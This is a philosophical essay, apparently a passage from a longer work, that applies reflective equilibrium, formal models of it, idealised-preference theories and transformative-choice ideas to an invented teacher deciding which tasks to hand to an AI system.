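The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method in 1955, but not for ethics. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) explains that he wanted to know what justifies our inferences and the rules behind them. He answered that they justify each other. We give up a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. The reasoning is circular, but Goodman thought the circle harmless because we can use each to correct the other.

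John Rawls brought a similar idea into ethics. In a 1951 essay he started from the judgements of "competent" moral judges, meaning any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education. By 1971, when *A Theory of Justice* named the method, he had stopped mentioning competent judges and concentrated on the conditions in which a person judges. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) lists four of them: the person wants to get the answer right, is calm, doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer, and is fairly confident or has held the same view for some time.

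These conditions rightly exclude Ana's irritation at eleven at night. But they also exclude whatever she thinks about marking, because she is unsure and would gain free evenings by handing it over. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would let such judgements in and reject them later if they don't hold up. They worry that a strict rule of impartiality could silence someone who feels she is being treated unfairly. Their argument is even stronger when people decide about their own lives, since almost everything Ana believes about her evenings concerns her own advantage.

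In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels expanded on a distinction Rawls had sketched between narrow and wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best fit her existing judgements and makes only small corrections to those judgements. In a wide one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, for example, human psychology or the purpose of morality, and any of her judgements may change. Rawls and Daniels both favoured the wide version, though Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument.

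### Ana looks for a principle

Ana starts with three judgements she holds calmly and confidently. She would hand over her tax return completely, keep reading to her child, and write condolence letters herself. She doesn't know what to do about marking, and hopes a principle drawn from the clear cases will help.

Ana's first idea is to hand over what she doesn't enjoy and keep what she does. This fits the tax return and, on most nights, bedtime reading. It would also settle the marking, which she would gladly give up. But she doesn't enjoy writing to a widow either; she puts the letter off, and it takes her three drafts. The principle implies that the AI system should write it. Ana is much surer that this is wrong than she ever was of the principle, so she drops the principle.

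Next she tries the principle of handing over activities that matter only for their results and keeping the rest. All three judgements fit this principle, going by her answers to the same-result test. It also explains why enjoyment looked like a plausible criterion at first, since people often enjoy the things they value for their own sake.

The principle doesn't settle the marking, however. To apply it, Ana has to know whether marking matters only for its result. She thought she would miss reading the essays even if a system marked them perfectly, but that might be mere attachment, and she can't find out by examining the principle. She has something close to a narrow equilibrium, in which the principle fits her existing opinions but doesn't help with the one question she had no opinion on.

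### Bringing in the rest of what she knows

To widen her search, Ana looks for facts. Suppose that she and a colleague re-mark twenty essays without seeing the system's marks. They find that it corrects spelling and grammar as accurately as they do, and that its comments on the last essay are as careful as those on the first. It also marks down essays whose argument is original but untidy. When she asks her pupils, most don't mind who corrects their commas, but they want a person to have followed their argument. (All of this is invented, and a real school might find something quite different.)

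She also considers a more general theory, that anyone who makes a decision about another person should be able to explain it and listen to an objection. This theory applies directly to marking, but Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements that the principle is meant to fit. If Ana believed in this duty to explain only because she dislikes the idea of AI marking, she would be counting the same dislike twice. But she also thinks a doctor should be able to say why he refused a treatment and a judge should give reasons for a sentence, and she thought so long before any machine could mark an essay.

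The result principle now has to change because it covers only what would be missing if the result simply appeared. If a pupil asks why she got a C, Ana owes her an answer, whether or not Ana gets anything out of reading essays. The principle also treats marking as a single activity, but the system is good at one part of it and poor at another. Ana's revised principle is that people should hand over the parts of an activity that matter only for their result, but do enough of the work themselves to answer for anything that goes out in their name.

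She can now let the system correct the language, since she can defend a corrected comma without having found the mistake herself. She will still read each essay for its argument and decide the grade, because she couldn't defend a grade for an argument she hadn't read. Since she has to read the essays anyway, she no longer needs to know whether she would miss reading them.

The new principle unexpectedly conflicts with her confident judgement that she could hand over her whole tax return. The return also goes out in her name, and if it is wrong, the tax office will come to her. She could keep her judgement by making an exception for tax, but the only reason she can think of is that she finds tax boring. So she changes the judgement. The system will prepare the return, and she will check its figures against her payslips before she files it.

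| Activity | What Ana thought at the start | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Hand it over completely | AI prepares it; Ana checks the figures and files it |
| Bedtime reading | Keep it | Keep it |
| Condolence letters | Keep them | Keep them |
| Marking | Unsure | AI corrects the language; Ana reads for the argument and decides the grade |

Ana stops here because she can't find another change that would make her judgements and her principle fit better. She may have to start again next year. If the system learned to recognise a good untidy argument, and the pupils came to prefer its explanations to hers, some of the facts she relied on would no longer be true. A colleague who objects to AI marking however well it works could include that objection as a starting judgement, and might well reach a different equilibrium. Ana also has less free time than she wanted, because she still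 has ninety essays to read.

### A version that a computer can run

Critics have complained that words like "fit" and "equilibrium" are too vague to guide anyone. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a formal model. The model starts with a pool of sentences about some topic, their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

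The model scores every combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each of which can be at most 1.

- **Account** measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each sentence that the theory implies but the person doesn't accept costs 0.3. If the total is d and the pool has N sentences (not counting negations), account is 1 − (d/N)².
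- **Systematicity** rewards a theory that covers a lot with few principles. With p principles and k sentences in the content, it is 1 − ((p − 1)/k)², so any theory with a single principle scores 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of her starting position, C₀, the person has kept. Each starting commitment that she has dropped or now denies costs 1 point, and new commitments cost nothing. If the total is e, faithfulness is 1 − (e/N)².

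Because of the squares, the first small misfit costs little and later ones cost more. The overall score is a weighted sum, like the one Ana used to compare ways of marking:

Z(C, T | C₀) = w₁ × account(C, T) + w₂ × systematicity(T) + w₃ × faithfulness(C | C₀),

where the weights add up to 1. Starting from her initial commitments, the person picks the theory with the highest score, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, then a theory again, and so on until nothing changes.

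The early part of Ana's search is a small example. The pool has six sentences: the enjoyment principle, the result principle, and the judgements that she should hand over the tax return, hand over the marking, write condolence letters herself and read the bedtime story herself. She starts by accepting the judgements about the tax return, the letters and the story. The enjoyment principle implies every judgement except the one about the letters, which it contradicts. The result principle implies her three starting judgements and leaves the marking open. Because the two principles conflict over the letters, each implies that the other is false.

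Suppose Ana combines her starting judgements with the enjoyment principle. The principle contradicts her judgement about the letters, for a penalty of 1 point. It also implies three things she hasn't accepted (the principle itself, the falsity of its rival, and handing over the marking), for a further penalty of 0.9. Account is therefore 1 − (1.9/6)², or 0.900. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used for their own examples, 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the score is 0.965.

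| Theory | Ana's commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her three judgements, each as a separate principle | Starting judgements | 0.998 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.862 |
| Enjoyment principle | Starting judgements | 0.900 | 1 | 1 | 0.965 |
| Enjoyment principle | Everything it implies, so she stops writing letters | 1 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Result principle | Everything it implies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

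The result principle wins, and the marking stays open, as it did when Ana reasoned informally. The list of her opinions in the top row matches what she thinks almost perfectly, but it isn't enough because it needs three principles to do so.

The third row is more troubling, because Ana gives up one of her firmest judgements with almost no loss in her score for faithfulness. If she had never thought of the result principle, it would not be in the pool, and the enjoyment principle would score highest. In the next step she would give up writing condolence letters, because this lowers faithfulness by 0.004 and raises account by 0.014. She would keep the letters only if faithfulness had a greater weight than account. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all commitments as equally firm, and they suggest weighting them. They also leave open who should choose the weights for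 the three measures. But no choice of weights would make up for a missing principle, and people overlook principles as easily as objectives.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues proved that each step leaves the score the same or higher and that the process always stops. But it can stop too early, because the person changes only her theory or only her commitments at each step and may miss a better combination that requires changing both at once. In 500 runs from random starting points on a pool of seven sentences, 95 per cent ended at the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those, the commitments and the theory's content matched exactly. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, 88 per cent reached the highest score.

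Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether different people would reach the same outcome. The study generated 13,000 random pools of seven sentences and gave each pool two random sets of starting commitments, to represent two people thinking about the same topic. About half of the 26,000 starting sets led to at least one ideal outcome, with the highest possible score and an exact match, and 77 per cent of those sets led to only one. In 2,444 pools both people had a single ideal outcome, and in 27 per cent of those pools it was the same one.

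The process did bring people somewhat closer. Freivogel also counted how often two people's views were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. In a smaller set of 30 pools, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. In a typical pool, the 870 starting points that led to an ideal outcome produced only 22 different outcomes, so the method rules out a great deal. Yet in all 30 pools, each sentence was part of some ideal outcome and its negation was part of another.

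Other simulations are less encouraging. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found that communities had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the Beisbart model. The results depended too heavily on the weights and the size of the pool to support a general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

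It is hard to say what this implies for real people. The sentences in Freivogel's pools had no meaning and the starting points were random, whereas two teachers at one school share many facts and opinions before they begin. They also have far more than seven sentences to think about. A pool of seven allows 2,186 starting positions, and a pool of a hundred allows too many for the computer to check. Freivogel expects that realistic cases would produce more outcomes.

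### Whether it only tidies up prejudice

Suppose Ana believes, calmly and with complete confidence, that a mother should read to her child at bedtime. She believes this because her own mother always did, while her father watched the news. If she then finds a principle that fits her belief, she may feel that she has justified something she merely picked up at home.

Richard Brandt raised this objection in 1979, arguing that the strength of a person's initial belief is no reason to think it credible, and that making such beliefs consistent may produce only a consistent fiction. Peter Singer makes a similar point with two cases. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one. Singer suggests that we evolved a strong emotional reaction to killing at close range,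 which our ancestors could do, but none to pulling a switch, which they couldn't. This would explain why the cases feel different without giving us any reason to treat them differently. Unease about a machine that comforts the bereaved might have a similar origin.

Defenders reply that this objection applies only to narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium includes background theories, and Singer's explanation is one of them, so anyone who finds it convincing can revise her judgements accordingly. Ana can ask whether she would think less of a father who read the story. If she wouldn't, she should replace "a mother" with "a parent" and see whether the rest of her view still holds.

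Singer thinks this reply makes the method "close to vacuous", because it turns every criticism of the method into a part of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this description but rejects the complaint. He points out that the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgements is beyond question or that another doesn't count.

The method has some content, as Scanlon rightly says, but it doesn't help Ana find her prejudices. She can correct for her upbringing only if she or someone else suspects that it is the cause. Thinking harder may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Ana would do better to use a test that doesn't depend on noticing the bias, such as imagining that the AI had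 always read the story, or to show her reasoning to someone who grew up differently. She could also ask an AI system for counterexamples, though that brings its own problems.

### Whether bad starting points survive

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010 by imagining someone who starts from the judgement that we are occasionally morally required to kill people at random. This person could be calm, confident and sincere, so the judgement could pass Rawls's conditions. Kelly and McGrath argue that it could then survive the process if the person adjusted everything else to fit. They contrast this with science, where someone who begins with baseless beliefs about fruit flies and then studies the flies by the best available methods will lose those beliefs. They say reflective equilibrium does not guarantee this, so the important task is to find out which starting judgements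 deserve any trust.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that Kelly and McGrath pay too little attention to what happens after the process begins. To reach a wide equilibrium, the would-be killer has to answer the arguments against him, not just note them. Those arguments rest on things he almost certainly believes too, such as that nobody may kill him at random, while his own judgement has no comparable support. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit they can't prove that his judgement would never survive the process. If it did, they say, it would be reasonable for him to accept it, though everyone else could reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

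This reply works well against a judgement that stands alone. The examples that Beisbart and colleagues ran support this, since the best-scoring states usually left out starting commitments that had little connection with the others. The reply works less well against a prejudice that many other beliefs support. A teacher might give pupils from poor families only the system's comments and save his own for the rest. He may also believe that poor pupils will leave school early, that they don't read comments and that a school should put its effort where it gets results. Each belief makes the others look more reasonable. Evidence that those pupils improve with better comments could undermine the whole set of beliefs, but he would have to look for it, and his beliefs give him little reason to.

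The same pressure to be systematic can remove judgements that are merely unusual. In the smaller pool, Ana gave up her judgement about condolence letters because it didn't fit the only principle available, though it was a perfectly good one. When a view she holds strongly doesn't fit an otherwise attractive theory, she should spend some time looking for another principle before giving up the view.

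### When people end up in different places

Ana has a colleague, Ben (also invented), whose daughter is the same age as her child. He goes through the same process and decides to let the AI system read the bedtime story while he lies next to his daughter and listens. He keeps the cooking, which he and his daughter do together, though Ana would readily hand it over. When somebody dies, he goes round with a casserole instead of writing.

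Critics of reflective equilibrium consider it a serious problem that two people can follow the method faithfully and reach opposite conclusions, because each conclusion then seems justified only for the person who reached it. Scanlon advises going back to find where they diverged. Perhaps one of them started from a judgement that the other would reject on reflection, or never considered an important principle. If neither can find a mistake, he thinks we may conclude that both views are equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism because anyone can assess whether the two views are equally justified.

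Most of Ana and Ben's disagreements don't need even this much defence. Ana believes she should read to her child, Ben believes he needn't read to his, and both beliefs can be true. In Freivogel's simulations, two people reached opposite verdicts on the same sentence, but Ana and Ben are making claims about different lives, with different children and different talents. It would be suspicious if everyone who thought carefully about their evenings decided to spend them the same way.

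Marking is different. Suppose Ben lets the system grade everything and reads an essay only when a pupil complains, because he thinks identical treatment matters more than a human reader. He and Ana now disagree about what a teacher owes a pupil, and being different people doesn't make them both right. Whether anyone follows a pupil's argument depends on which class she is in. The school may have to settle on one rule, and it can't get one by asking each teacher to reflect alone.

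Even in private matters, Ana has reason to worry if she could have reached a different conclusion. In Freivogel's simulations, nearly a quarter of the starting points that led to an ideal outcome led to more than one, depending on how the model broke ties between equally good options. Ana made similar arbitrary choices without noticing. She happened to think about condolence letters before marking, and she refused to make an exception for tax on an evening when she was feeling strict. She can check how much this mattered by starting again a month later, with marking first and without her notes. If this time she decides to let the system read the bedtime story, she should hold off on accepting either answer, because her child will be this age only once.

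## What a better-informed self would choose

Ana might reach different conclusions in different months because what she knows and feels changes. Some philosophers consider her idealised preference, which is what she would want if she were better informed and thought more clearly. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes a family of theories on which a person's good depends on what she would desire with, for example, full information or full experience, rather than on what she desires now. These theories explain how Ana can be wrong about what is good for her without giving anyone else the right to decide it.

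Ana's cello playing is a good test case because she plays only for herself. Suppose she has to practise to keep playing the pieces she likes. On most free evenings she now asks the AI system for cello music instead and listens from the sofa, feeling guilty and wishing she felt like practising. Should she keep practising, or let the system supply the music?

### Four tests for the same evening

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that if all or almost all people who know two pleasures clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. He expected these people to choose pleasures that use the higher faculties, even if those brought some discontent. To apply his test, Ana would have to ask people who have both played an instrument and lived with unlimited music made to their taste. If nearly all of them prefer playing, she should keep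 it up.

Some of the people she asks may have given up playing years ago and not miss it. Mill thought that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones, often for lack of time or opportunity. That may be true of some former cellists. But if giving up an instrument disqualifies a person from judging, only people who kept playing can vote, and the result will always favor playing.

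In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Ana has a first-order desire to lie on the sofa and listen, and a second-order desire to want to practise. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. Ana's is such a case, because she wants the urge to practise to get her off the sofa. By contrast, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. If Ana's second-order desire decides the matter, she should practise.

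Frankfurt was explaining what makes a will free, so using his idea to decide what is good for people stretches it. The philosopher Gary Watson also objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the others. Ana may want to want to practise only because she likes to think of herself as musical.

Richard Brandt's test could expose that motive. In the 1979 book in which he attacked reflective equilibrium, he proposed confronting a desire with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, without using praise, blame or appeals to prestige to influence the result. He called the desire rational if it survived. Suppose Ana learns from old recordings that two years of practising for an hour a week have not improved her playing. She also realises that she first wanted to practise at fifteen, to impress a teacher. She recalls both facts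 whenever she reproaches herself. If after a few weeks she no longer wants to practise but wants to listen as much as ever, Brandt's test implies that she should stop practising.

But a desire can fade for bad reasons. If Ana kept picturing the sheep's intestines once used for cello strings, she might lose her desire to play the cello without learning any reason not to play it. Brandt also accepted that some desires acquired early in childhood might survive any amount of information, and so count as rational however they arose.

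In 1986, Peter Railton instead treated the better-informed self as an adviser. For Railton, what matters is what this adviser would want for the actual person, which can differ from what the adviser wants for himself. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, a fully informed Ana would have no use for a cello lesson, since she would already know everything the teacher could tell her, but she might well want the actual Ana to take one. Suppose the informed Ana knows that the actual Ana dislikes practising mainly because she does it alone, and that three colleagues need a cellist for some easy quartets. She would want Ana to join them rather than practise alone.

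| Test | Whose preference counts | Verdict on practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | People who know both pleasures | Keep it up |
| Frankfurt | Ana's, about her own desires | Keep it up |
| Brandt | Ana's, after she has faced the facts | Give it up and listen |
| Railton | A fully informed Ana's, on the actual Ana's behalf | Give it up and join the quartet |

These four verdicts rest on invented facts and might agree if the facts were different. Although they disagree here, none of them supports Ana's current habit of planning to practise, listening instead and feeling bad about it.

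### Whether anyone could know enough

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like for Ana. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could hold all that experience. One of his examples is an Amish person who has never known another way of life. Part of what that life is like comes from not knowing the alternatives, so an adviser who remembers living in a city cannot fully experience it. Similarly, Ana is delighted when she gets a passage right after three weeks of failing, but an adviser who has already played it perfectly in other lives would struggle to share her delight.

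Sobel considered letting the adviser live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But the adviser would still have to compare the lives from a single point of view, with whatever character she had by then. Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, that an adviser with so much experience might be so different from Ana that Ana could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should matter to her.

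Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, takes that worry further by imagining himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced Carlsmith wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which he can't explain to the original Carlsmith, and thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It is unclear whether he has discovered something precious or just turned into an alien.

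These objections weaken the theory more than its everyday use. To choose better, Ana needs a few particular facts rather than the experience of every possible life. For example, she could find out how a friend feels five years after selling her cello and whether the quartet would put up with her playing. She can learn some of what she lacks only by living with the change. But the objections do show that she can't treat the fully informed adviser as a real authority who already has an answer for her.

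### Which better self

Even if Ana could be fully informed, there might be more than one fully informed version of her. Carlsmith points out that the order in which a person learns things may affect what she ends up valuing. If Ana spends a month listening to flawless playing before she tries the quartet, she may find her own sound unbearable and never go back. If she joins the quartet first, she may later use the same recordings to work out her fingering. Both versions of Ana have heard the same music and played with the same people, but only the one who joined the quartet first still wants to play.

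Someone therefore has to choose the right route to a better-informed self, and Carlsmith considers three ways to choose it. The first relies only on something neutral, such as full information. But Ana can't use facts alone to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. If the procedure also requires vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood, whoever designed it has already made some judgements about what matters.

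A second way is to use whatever kind of reflection Ana favours now. But she may be torn about that too, or mistaken. For example, she might trust only the conclusions she reaches alone, even though she needed a conversation with a colleague to realise how much she dislikes practising by herself.

The third is to use the kind of reflection she would favour after reflecting well. This is circular, because she needs to know what counts as reflecting well before she can start. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, since successful brainwashing would pass that test. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers would say it had opened their eyes. An altruist who hasn't read it has to decide whether it would enlighten or corrupt her, and she can only judge by the values she has now.

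Defenders can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith allows that they might, and that even partial agreement would be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. He suggests treating imagined selves as advisers and deciding for oneself how far to trust each of them. He thinks that at some point a person stops discovering what she values and starts creating it by choosing.

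That seems right about Ana's cello. If her possible selves all regretted selling it, she would have a good reason to keep it. But if half of them played and half listened, there would be no single right answer for her to discover, and she could reasonably become either kind of person.

### The same idea for everyone at once

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied idealised preference to humanity as a whole. It proposed a goal for a very powerful AI system, since people's present wishes and any list of values its programmers wrote could both be mistaken. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains, the system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then look for the wishes that converged. Where wishes diverged, Yudkowsky wanted the system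 to keep options open instead of choosing between them. People's better-informed wishes about cellos would probably diverge, so the proposal would settle few questions like Ana's.

Yudkowsky soon added a note that the text had gone out of date in two days, though it wasn't far wrong. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he came to think he had confused a starting procedure for an AI system with a description of a good place to live. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he called the approach unworkable for a first attempt at this kind of AI because human values are too complex to get right the first time.

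### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

All these theories assume that the right kind of reflection improves what people want. Psychologists have tested one ordinary kind of reflection by asking people to explain their tastes.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Trained tasters had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, which publishes videos of scientific methods. The students tasted the jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half explained how they had chosen their university subject, and then everyone rated the jams. The ratings of those who had explained their jam preferences had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.55 for the other students, according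 to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a 2023 book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

In another study, of 243 students, Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their feelings about university courses and others to assess every feature of every course. Both exercises moved students' choices further from expert opinion, which here meant other students' evaluations of the courses. Wilson and Schooler thought that rating so many features made the options look more alike. Ana's worksheet for comparing ways of marking resembles the second exercise, but it had only three objectives, so it probably carries less of this risk.

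The expert tasters are in effect Mill's judges, since they know all the jams. But a student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam hasn't obviously made a mistake. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed this objection by asking the choosers themselves, a few weeks later, how satisfied they were with their choice. They showed 43 female students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student could then choose a poster to take home, without being observed.

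Of the students who hadn't given reasons, 95 per cent took an art poster, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the students by telephone. They asked each student whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it and what price she would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the others, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them.

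Wilson and colleagues think that people find it easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. When students looked for reasons, they found about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. The researchers' explanation is that the students adopted the opinion those reasons supported, then forgot the reasons at home and returned to their old taste. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only six of the students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster answered the telephone questions. A return to their old taste also can't explain why students who gave reasons and still took an art poster seemed less satisfied than those who hadn't given reasons.

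Newell and Shanks have doubts about the jam study too. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but only five students took part. According to Dewey in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, the two psychologists also argue that much of the evidence that unconscious processes explain people's decisions fails to replicate.

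Neither the jam study nor the poster study seems to have had a large, direct replication. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (2020) cites a later experiment by Nordgren and Dijksterhuis on how consistent people's preferences are, which had a similar result. The best-known failed replication in this area concerns a different claim, that people choose better after a distraction because they go on thinking unconsciously. A Dutch team tested this on almost 400 people and found no benefit. About 60 per cent chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not, so the experiment also found no harm in deliberating when people compare options by their listed features.

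The jam and poster results therefore count against a fairly narrow kind of reflection, in which people try to explain a taste they find hard to put into words. Wilson and colleagues stress that they are not attacking introspection in general, and they cite evidence that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt it in the same way. The effect also seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses, though the difference was not statistically reliable. They expect that explaining a preference for something like a can opener would cause little trouble, because the reasons people can think of are probably the real ones.

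Ana can safely list her reasons for handing over her tax return, since that is a practical choice, much like choosing a can opener, but she should be more careful with the cello. If an interviewer uses laddering and keeps asking why playing matters to her, she may say that it relaxes her, since that is easy to put into words, and then conclude that a recording would do just as well. Before selling the instrument, she would do better to play on some evenings and listen on others, note how each felt without explaining it, and see whether she still wants to sell three weeks later. These experiments give her no reason to avoid finding out how much practice her favourite piece needs, or whether the quartet has found another cellist.

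## When delegation changes the person who decides

All the methods so far take Ana as she is now. Her weights reflect how much she cares today about free evenings and knowing her pupils. Reflective equilibrium starts from judgements she already holds, and even a fully informed Ana would be advising the present one. This works if her values stay much the same whatever she decides. But if a year of AI marking makes her care less about her pupils' arguments, she will be living with a choice she made when her values were different.

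### Big decisions and small steps

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change people in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what it is like, which she could not have learned any other way. It transforms her personally if it changes things like her core preferences and life goals. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has looked after her mother for ten years may face a similar choice when an AI system could take over the reminders, conversation and overnight monitoring. She can hardly imagine her days without this work, and giving it up may change what she thinks a daughter owes her mother. Paul suggests that people in this position can still decide whether they want to find out who they would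 become.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already written about such choices in *Big Decisions* (2006), which compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, a theory that works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) illustrates the idea with shopping. Planning the week's groceries is a medium-sized decision, suited to weighing pros and cons. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, where weighing would be silly. A big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to weigh it. Ullmann-Margalit called making such a decision "opting", and reserved the word for people who know they are making one and can't undo it.

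Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, contrasts opting with drifting, in which a person changes just as much through small steps that never seem to call for a decision. Most delegation is probably drift. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger lists moving to another country, changing career and becoming a parent among the decisions that change who people are. Accepting a suggested comment on an essay seems too minor to add to that list, but such steps can accumulate. Suppose that in September, after careful thought, Ana lets the system correct spelling. In November, during a bad cold, she lets it draft the comments too. By February she reads an essay only if its grade looks odd, though she never decided to stop reading the others.

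### How values shrink, grow and get replaced

The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. If Ana's school made AI marking compulsory, she might soon say that she had never much liked reading essays. She could also have learned something true about herself. Elster thought that a preference learned from experience should survive when the old option returns, whereas an adaptive one may not. If the school let Ana mark essays again and she found that she wanted to, that would suggest her dislike had been adaptive.

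Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. Someone who takes a music appreciation class in order to love music can't fully explain why music is worth loving, because that is what she hopes to learn from the class. A trainee at Ana's school might mark essays for a similar reason. Experienced teachers have told him that he will come to recognize a pupil's thinking in an essay, but he can't yet. If he hands over the marking now, he loses a value he was only beginning to acquire, and no survey of his preferences would record the loss. This doesn't justify keeping every apprenticeship, because many people who take up the cello never come to love it, and a trainee can't know beforehand whether he will come to value marking.

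The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simpler version supplied by an institution or device, usually as a number. A person who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about steps instead. Suppose Ana's marking system displays a writing score for each class. She used to want her pupils to think for themselves, but after a term she plans her lessons around the score. Delegation encourages value capture because tasks are easiest to hand over when someone can check the results. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend delegating a task only if its result can be verified, and otherwise splitting it up further. This is sensible advice for avoiding errors, but a teacher who follows it will find spelling and paragraph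 structure much easier to specify than independent thought.

### Whose values count

A footnote in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring in exactly the way he had feared, and was happy. It is hard to say whether he chose well, because his earlier self disapproved of the person he became, while his later self had no objections.

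Another post from Oxford University Press discusses whether someone deciding about adopting a child should go by her values at the time, those of her possible future selves, or a compromise. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise, which is to score each option by the values of the different selves who would live through it and take a weighted average. Suppose Ana uses this method to decide about her marking.

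| | Score from Ana now | Score from Ana after a year of it | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep marking | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hand it over | 30 | 80 | 55 |

With equal weights, she should keep marking. Handing it over is the better choice only if the later Ana's score counts for more than 60 per cent of the total.

It is hard to know whether 80 from the later Ana means as much as 80 from the present one, just as it is hard to compare two people's happiness. Pettigrew's proposal also seems to favour choices that make people easy to please. If a year of AI marking left Ana delighted with anything the system produced, her delight would raise the score. Pettigrew allows her to give less weight to a later self who has little in common with her, but she would have to use her present values to decide how much less. The calculation is still useful, because to do it she has to state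 how far she is willing to defer to someone she hasn't yet become, but it can't help her if she drifts into delegating without ever doing it.

### What happens to skill

MacIntyre argues that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. If he is right, doing less marking may make Ana worse at judging whether to keep it, as well as worse at marking.

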